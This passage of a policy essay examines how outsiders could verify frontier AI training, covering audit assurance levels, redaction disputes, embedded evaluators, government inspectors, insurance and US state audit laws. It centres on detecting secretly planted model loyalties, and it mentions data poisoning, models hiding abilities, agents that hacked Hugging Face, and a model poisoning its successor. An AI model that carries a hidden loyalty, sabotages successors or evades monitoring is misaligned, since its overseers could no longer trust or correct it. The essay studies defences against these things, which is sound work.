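| Lawyers' advice on the contractor's licence | Legal privilege | The auditor reads the licence instead | A note that it did not see the advice |

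Very little of this has to leave the lab. The run has one parent checkpoint, one data manifest, one version of the code, one model that generated data, and eight saved checkpoints, the last of which is the output. Hashes of these 12 items total 768 characters, less than half a page.

An auditor can attest that a company used its declared learning rate without knowing what the rate was. A program can compare the declared rate with the one used and report only whether they match. An outsider who had to judge whether the settings were safe would need to see much more, so an audit of the process can protect some secrets better than a full safety review can.

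The training examples are the hardest part, because someone has to read them. The company could replace each taxpayer's name with a code, using the same code every time that name appears. A real taxpayer would probably appear in only a few examples, while the beneficiary of a secret loyalty might appear in hundreds. If one code appeared 300 times, the auditor could ask who it stood for. This wouldn't work if the examples promoted the beneficiary's interests without using a name.

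The specialist who reads the code will remember some of the method. Brundage and colleagues propose letting only part of the audit team see such material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could reasonably ask that specialist not to work at a rival for a fixed period. Restricting the whole audit firm this way would be excessive, because most of its staff would have seen only hashes, counts and coded logs.

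### Who controls what the auditor publishes

A company could give an auditor full access but bar it from publishing what it finds. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But in October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication.

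Until at least 5 October, AI labs wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not seek approval over entire reports, but that it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers disclose when it has made large cuts.

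Companies have a reasonable case for removing real secrets, and an audit firm new to the work may well misunderstand what it sees. Brundage and colleagues also think companies should have a chance to correct factual errors. A right to sign off goes much further, because the company could withhold approval until the auditor softens its conclusion. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Another source said the details companies regard as crucial secrets can be the ones readers need to judge a model's risks.

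METR's report shows this overlap. OpenAI let the researchers describe the scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other information that wasn't already public. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. The public report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One of the noted cuts covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model. That information was background in an investigation of an attack, but it would be central to an audit of training.

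METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's team had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

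A commenter on an online version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies refuse. That seems right for serious incidents, because an investigator who depends on the company's invitation can't insist on much.

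The two sides should be able to agree more easily on a routine attestation, because its conclusion reveals almost nothing. For example, "Run 31 followed its declaration, except that one approval came a day late" gives away no training method. The auditor should therefore have the final say over the conclusion and over whether to disclose that an important detail was left out. The company could ask the auditor to leave out specific details, and an independent expert could settle disputes.

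Since a public attestation needs public criteria, the company could publish its standing rules and put each run's declaration in a confidential annex. The public report could include a hash of the annex so that later changes can be detected.

Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board, company executives and sometimes regulators. If the auditor suspects an executive, the report should go to the independent directors and a regulator first. Otherwise, the executive could learn what the auditor had found in time to hide the remaining evidence.

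Members of the public who see only a summary have to trust the auditor. The summary should at least state which records the auditor saw, which ones the company refused to provide, who chose the samples, and whether any important redactions remain. Government reviews can be even harder to judge, because the public can't tell what passing a test means if its rules are secret. The Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

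## Private auditors: competence, independence and oversight

When a company keeps its training records secret, the public has to trust the auditors who read them. Brundage and colleagues want most of these auditors to work for private organisations under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should control all AI oversight.

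Their January 2026 paper is the most complete design for such audits so far. They define "frontier AI auditing" as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and judging its practices against relevant standards, with deep, secure access to information the company doesn't publish. This includes checking for tampering with training. They list the sabotage of highly capable systems among the security risks, and want the lead auditor to make sure that nobody overlooks data poisoning.

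They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole. A developer has many checkpoints, research models and versions made for particular customers. An auditor could correctly report that the company controls its main product well and still miss a riskier model elsewhere.

### What each assurance level adds

At each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL), the auditor takes less on trust. The cost figures below are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

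| Level | General access | Evidence about training | Length and cost | What it can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Questions to several versions of the model; a few internal documents | The company's own statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Some view of the model's internals; staff interviews; incident records | Samples of logs, parts of the training data, and records of how the company used its chips | Months; $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
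| AAL-3 | All models, staff and decisions | All training data, with detailed logs and cryptographic proofs | Several years; several million dollars a year | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus surprise inspections by separate teams | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, and hardware checks | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

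They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Neither level is well suited to finding a secret loyalty, because even at AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. That is reasonable if a junior engineer has tampered with training without the knowledge of an honest management, but not if the chief executive ordered the tampering.

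Training records become central at AAL-3, where the auditor can review major runs as they happen and interview anyone involved. The auditor could conclude, for example, that the company carried out no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. That conclusion would not rule out a secret round of fine-tuning.

### Verifying a company that may be lying

An AAL-4 auditor has to assume that people with plenty of money and skill are trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

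The company would keep logs that reveal any later alteration, using open-source tools that experts had mathematically verified. Auditors would check the hardware and destroy sample chips to look for signs of tampering. Several audit teams, chosen independently and sharing no tools or suppliers, would arrive unannounced. Whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing unreported computing power. Other experts would attack the verification system to find ways to defeat it.

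Nobody can do all this yet. The hardest part is proving that the company has left nothing out, because an employee can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a safeguard in moments. Even if an auditor had a complete picture, it could be wrong a day later, so the monitoring would have to be continuous.

Auditors would also need a safe way to inspect the most sensitive records. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have used secure hardware to let an evaluator and a developer work together without exposing their secrets to each other, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

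### What outside reviewers have seen

In practice, outsiders have mostly worked on narrower questions. The Frontier Model Forum, describing its members' practice in 2025, gives three reasons for bringing them in. They can confirm the company's own tests by repeating them or examining the reasoning, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. This work covers what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The Forum's account explicitly excludes broader auditing.

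Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or even basic documents about training. The deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of included some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer restrictions, and one staff interview. On some points, the evaluators had only private assurances from the company.

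The best-documented reviews are by METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and its method would not have worked against a developer determined to game the review.

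METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but should have analysed some of it further. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises a more serious objection to Anthropic's case on automated research, arguing that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

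The review most relevant to secret loyalties came in October. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, a category that presumably includes a loyalty planted by an insider. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part of the report that contains this claim. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not compare it with training records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but did neither.

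Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said it was showing training information to evaluators instead of the public partly because the information is commercially sensitive.

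METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR did disagree with Anthropic publicly. In an accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

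Neither these reviewers nor METR's team at OpenAI attested that a company had trained a model by its declared process. They were assessing risks or investigating an incident. Brundage and colleagues note that attestation faces a more basic obstacle because companies have rarely made claims specific enough for anyone to verify.

### Too few qualified people

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law, endorsed by Anthropic and OpenAI, that requires third-party safety audits of AI models (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Later that month, the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) said that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

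Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. When they wrote, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. By that standard, an audit of training would need specialists in data collection, reinforcement learning and computing clusters, as well as people who can test controls and interview staff. If each team had 15 members, continuous audits of ten developers would take 150 people. Putting two separate teams in each company would take 300, which could be most of the field.

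Accountants could fill some of these posts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence. Neither group, he adds, is automatically qualified to assess everything. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, but the point is sound. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit and let that auditor hire specialists. They would also train academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

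The people who know most about frontier training have often worked for a frontier developer, and many still own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but might let recent employees do narrow technical jobs. In a search for secret loyalties in a model, this exception could leave former employees checking a friend's work, or even their own.

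Auditors also need good security. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive. An audit firm holding training records from several developers would be a much more attractive target.

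### Why an auditor might be lenient

An auditor may be lenient with a client whose fees it depends on. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and the firm audited work it had helped design.

One safeguard is to limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from a single client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent. A firm that charged every client the same and did no other work would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and at least 11 for a 10 per cent limit. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for an audit, so Brundage and colleagues suggest the limit may have to be higher.

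An auditor that refuses the company's money still faces pressure, because the company decides which auditors get access. METR has admitted that worry about future access influenced some of its drafting in the OpenAI investigation. An auditor whose reputation depends on access to the leading labs has a lot to lose from a harsh report.

Assessors have tried to protect themselves with common rules. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked frontier companies to use evaluators that they do not own or govern and that do no other significant business with them. The signatories also asked that no payment depend on the findings and that evaluators keep full editorial control. They want evaluators to assess companies' training practices too, but don't ask for an attestation.

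The Forum, whose founding members include METR, has a longer set of rules called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these rules leave large loopholes. They don't cover an evaluator's recent employment at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers. The donors who fund the work may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister offers him a job at her AI company, at four times his salary, while he is evaluating it. AEF-1 also can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. Stricter disclosure rules would close the other gaps fairly easily, but this one would remain for as long as access is voluntary.

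Friendship can also weaken an auditor's judgement. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing evaluators alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares this concern but says auditors need access to people more than to documents. He is probably right on both points for audits of training. An engineer can explain in five minutes why a run restarted from an older checkpoint, and the auditor might not find the reason in the logs. Auditors can interview engineers without working alongside them.

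### Choosing between the remedies

Rotating auditors most directly addresses the friendships they form with the company's staff. US law already requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. A fixed term that the company could neither renew nor cut short would also reduce the auditor's fear of losing the contract. But a new audit firm would have to learn the training system from scratch, and more outsiders would learn the company's secrets. AAL-3 audits also depend on an engagement lasting several years. Replacing the people on site every year or two while keeping the same firm would be a better compromise.

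Payment through a third party could remove the financial pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay. They don't yet recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but at AAL-3 they would forbid the audited company from paying. Auditing ten developers at $5 million each would cost $50 million a year, less than training one leading model. Whoever pays should also choose the auditor, since a company that keeps the choice can still pick a lenient one.

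Licensing would help with competence. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting organisations and certifying individuals at several grades, with specialities such as information security. Several US bills would license assessors, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on what qualifications and independence evaluators need. Desai also wants minimum qualifications, which would probably benefit an established firm like Schellman. But nobody has yet completed an attestation of frontier training, so examiners would have little experience to draw on. A licence also can't show that its holder did the work, which was the concern in the allegations about Delve.

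Liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, but too much would drive them away. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million and faces a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 billion for missing a backdoor. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it should refuse the job. Capping its liability at $20 million would cut the expected loss to $200,000. Brundage and colleagues favour narrow legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, as long as it doesn't create a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. Even well-designed liability would be a weak incentive here, because a secret loyalty could stay hidden for years after the audit.

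A public regulator of auditors could check the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with standards that need government approval and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reach the same conclusion. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it might be able to inspect every audit. Inspection would not guarantee good work, as the PCAOB's results show. To limit capture, Brundage and colleagues want many of the regulator's board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and suggest that several governments could appoint them.

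The regulator would also need to say what auditors must examine. Desai notes that the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies calls for independent assessments but doesn't define independence or say who may carry them out, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Mandatory audits can have a similar flaw. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A law that required safety audits but gave auditors no right to see training records would likewise be too narrow.

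Of these remedies, a regulator would help most against secret loyalties, if it could appoint auditors and force companies to admit them. Auditors would then not need the cooperation of an executive who might be a suspect.

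## Government inspectors and insurers as verifiers

A government could send its own inspectors instead of relying on private auditors. They would not depend on the company for fees, and a law could let them inspect without its permission. An insurer also has a reason to check how a company trains its models, because it may have to pay if the company's controls fail.

### What government institutes test now

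In the United States, the government inspector would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

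Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Experts from other agencies can take part, in classified facilities if necessary.

NIST describes only work on models and mentions no right to see training data, logs or approvals. CAISI might therefore discover that a model helps with cyberattacks, but not that someone swapped a checkpoint. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. If a developer makes such a version by extra training, CAISI is testing different weights from the ones customers use.

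The UK AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary cooperation and mostly evaluates models and their safeguards. Its researchers know a lot about tampering, having worked on the experiment with 250 poisoned documents and the auditing game in which models hid their abilities. But that expertise doesn't give them access to a company's records, and Anthropic has reportedly declined to submit a model to British review.

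In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) makes a good case for government assessors. There are only about five frontier labs, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private profession built from scratch. The government already has classified intelligence and secure computers. It lacks model access, the latest methods and enough specialists, but could acquire them.

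Khan examined a framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The deadline rule would be a serious weakness in a check of training, since tracing a model's ancestors could take months. Khan also wants companies to file unredacted versions of their public reports with a regulator, which could check whether the public versions left anything out.

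### Evaluators who work inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

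Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. The outline lists testing and auditing separately from embedded evaluators, and also includes risk assessments, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. The separation makes sense because a good tester outside the company can examine a model but can't see who decided how to train it.

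Between the two essays, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent directors, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The controls should cover training, but the accord doesn't list tampering by insiders among its risks, which are cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that hack other systems. The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

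Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted several teams. OpenAI announced its four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research and Transluce test models for deception and similar behaviour, Goodfire studies models' internals, and the fourth team is METR.

| Evaluators | What they can see | Main limit |
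| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams; conversations with staff | Anthropic can redact certain kinds of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of interventions in training | It can't freely publish what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run |
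| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | The tests, not the training process |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's work comes closest to an attestation, because it starts with specific claims and tests them. The first claim is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that such subversion includes attempts to undermine the controls on a model's successors. A training run could pass that test and still depart from its declared process, for example because an engineer used unapproved data.

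Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that an executive had ordered a secret change, and Apollo could not establish this independently, OpenAI would have to confirm the accusation before Apollo could publish it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least warn readers.

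OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone.

Anthropic's terms are more generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the METR team at Anthropic has company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Yet Anthropic cut METR's November assessment heavily, saying the removed information could help other developers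 move faster. Training records would often be sensitive for the same reason.

### What a resident could notice

Suppose an executive orders a secret round of fine-tuning one Saturday and has an administrator edit the logs on Monday to hide it. An auditor who visits for four weeks a year has about an 8 per cent chance of being there that week. Otherwise, the auditor will arrive months later and find consistent records. A resident evaluator could have kept the hashes from Friday, and might hear an engineer ask why the cluster was busy all weekend.

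Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists similar advantages. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during development, follow the decisions behind it and talk to the people involved. They can also examine models used only inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that an internal model could try to poison its successor long before either model is released to the public.

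Six people can't follow every experiment, and they will overhear less as AI agents do more of the research. They would need the agents' transcripts as well as conversations with staff. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see, how they should report it, or who should pay them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so a harsh finding could put a large commercial relationship at risk for Accenture.

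Nuclear and bank inspectors have much more authority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear plant, reassigns them after several years, and can order a reactor to shut down. Federal bank examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has nothing comparable. It has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic at all. That goes too far, since METR has publicly disagreed with the company. Revoking METR's access would also embarrass Anthropic, though that would hardly stop an executive who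 was planning to seize power.

Inspectors with authority can still miss problems or fail to get them fixed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors had missed. The operator later admitted that employees had misled the commission, and agreed to pay $28 million. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve counted 31 warnings that the bank had not resolved when it failed in 2023.

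### If the government wants a loyal model

A government may want a model loyal to itself, so a state inspector could take part in the tampering. Forethought warns that company leaders, government officials or foreign adversaries might introduce secret loyalties. In one scenario, a head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The military rushes to deploy them without deciding how they should handle illegal orders, and some later follow such orders. Building in the loyalty secretly would avoid a public argument over such a demand.

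An inspector who could change files might plant the loyalty directly. Read-only access would prevent that, but the inspector could still tell an intelligence agency how the company's data filters work, helping the agency write poisoned text that gets past them. Most simply, the government could press the company to tamper with a model and tell the inspector to approve it, and classification would keep both instructions from the public. This pressure would be stronger if the government also had emergency or licensing powers over the company, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would provide.

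Using several inspectors can reduce the risk that tampering is covered up. If each of three inspectors independently had a 20 per cent chance of covering it up, the chance that all three would do so is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that a president who controls all three orders a cover-up, the total risk is nearly 11 per cent. The inspectors therefore need different superiors, and at least one of them should work for someone outside the executive.

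In the United States, Congress could run the second inspection with the kind of technical staff that Forethought wants legislatures to have, perhaps at the Government Accountability Office. These inspectors would need security clearances for classified work, and legislators from the president's party might not press hard for answers. But a president would still find the inspectors much harder to control than CAISI, whose officials were reportedly asked to report informally to a White House office.

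Inspectors could also share their findings with an independent body. If the company sent every checkpoint's hash to CAISI, to Congress's inspectors and to an outside custodian at the same time, no single recipient could later substitute a different record. A foreign institute could be another recipient, and the EU's AI Office has some legal powers of its own over companies that sell models in Europe. None of this would work for military models that the government kept from everyone else. For those, Forethought recommends buying from several providers and making sure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

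### How insurance could require an audit

An insurer can get information without powers of inspection, because it can refuse to cover a company that won't answer its questions. If an AI developer wanted $300 million of liability cover (insurance against claims by people its models harm), the insurer would start with an application form. Its questions might cover who can start a training run, whether two people approve all data, and whether the company has ever found an unauthorised change.

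A company that gives its insurer a false answer can lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication, an extra check when people log in. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

An insurer could require a lab to have certain controls as a condition of cover and send an auditor to test them. It would set the premium by estimating how often it would have to pay and how much, then adding its costs and a profit. A lab with better controls might get a discount. If someone made a claim, investigators would need the training records to tell whether the cause was tampering or an accident.

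Insurers also commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing by the company they insure. They can cover theft by a junior employee, because the company is the victim, but the law often treats a chief executive's actions as the company's own. Insurance might therefore cover a loyalty that an engineer planted in a model, but not one that the chief executive planted.

### The market for AI insurance

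Insurers have been adding AI exclusions to ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to developing AI as well as using it. That exclusion would probably apply to claims over a tampered training run.

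Frontier developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one source disputed the figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering using investors' money to settle large claims.

Specialist policies mostly cover losses from AI products that perform badly. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began covering losses from faulty AI tools such as chatbots in 2025. It assesses the AI before insuring it.

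The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the accountants' partner in the planned certification, connects insurance to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, and data handling. Companies must pass tests and an audit to be certified, so the market already has a form of auditing before insurance coverage. AIUC-1 also calls for companies to record who approved important changes to an AI system, much as a declared training process would.

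But many companies that sell AI agents build them on another company's model and know little about how that company trained it. None of these insurers is known to make cover depend on an outside check that a frontier developer followed its declared training process.

### Why insurers may not look for secret loyalties

Insurers are good at pricing losses that are frequent and limited in size. If 1,000 companies use similar chatbots and 100 of them each lose $50,000 a year, the average loss is $5,000 per company. After a few years, the insurer can see which controls reduce claims and set premiums accordingly.

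Insurers have no such experience with secret loyalties. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a secret loyalty that causes $100 billion of damage. That would be one disaster every 200 years on average, so an insurer could not tell from past claims whether the true chance was ten times higher.

The limit on the policy also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent the disaster. The expected damage from one developer is $100 million a year, but the insurer would pay at most $300 million, so its expected loss is only $300,000 a year. It would not pay $5 million for a continuous audit to avoid that loss, but it might pay for the cheapest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale, which can't catch deliberate concealment.

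Many liability policies pay for claims made while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. If an insider planted a hidden loyalty in a model in 2027 and someone discovered it in 2031, the 2031 insurer might have to pay, so the 2027 insurer would have less reason to inspect training that year. The claimant would also have to prove that the loyalty caused the loss. If the loyalty helped someone seize power, that person might control the courts that would hear the claim.

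The best case for insurance comes from nuclear power. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance.

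A similar pool could give AI developers a financial reason to have one another audited. If four developers each had to contribute up to $2 billion when a fifth caused a disaster, together they could lose up to $8 billion. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance, their combined expected loss would be $8 million a year, enough to justify a $5 million audit of the fifth developer. They would have to hire an independent inspector, since no developer would let a rival read its training records.

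Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that the government provide compulsory cover for AI risks too large for private insurers, and charge each developer according to its risk. To estimate that risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would not need data on past claims, but experts who had never seen a company's training records could only guess at its risk from insiders. A government insurer could insist on an audit first, but it would have the same conflict of interest as a government inspector if officials wanted the model to be loyal to them.

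## What American law and bills require

No American law requires outsiders to verify how a company trained a model. A statute could compel access, but for now insurers and embedded evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, and the White House accord creates no legal duty. Illinois comes closest to requiring verification. From 2028, it will require yearly audits of whether large developers follow their own frontier AI frameworks, and these audits will cover training only as far as each developer's framework does.

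### Three earlier attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer met the bill's requirements, including following a safety protocol the developer wrote itself. The attorney general could have asked for the full audit report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people use them.

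New York's RAISE Act also originally required an annual audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2025. The state will be able to fine large developers that break their own frameworks, but the act doesn't require anyone independent to check whether they have.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same gap. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, but no outsider has to test that protection. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the Illinois audit as having "no analog in California or New York law".

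### What an Illinois auditor must check

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers must hire an outside auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result, but the developer chooses the auditor.

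The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that fails to do so breaks the law. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define internal controls. The Act's only example is whether the company has appointed senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. An auditor could read the term as an accountant would and test who can change the training data, code and checkpoints. But an auditor could also follow the example and check only job descriptions and sign-off procedures, and developers will probably prefer to hire one who does.

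The Act also does not specify whether audits must provide reasonable assurance or only limited assurance, which requires much less testing. It calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices."

### When the audit would reach training

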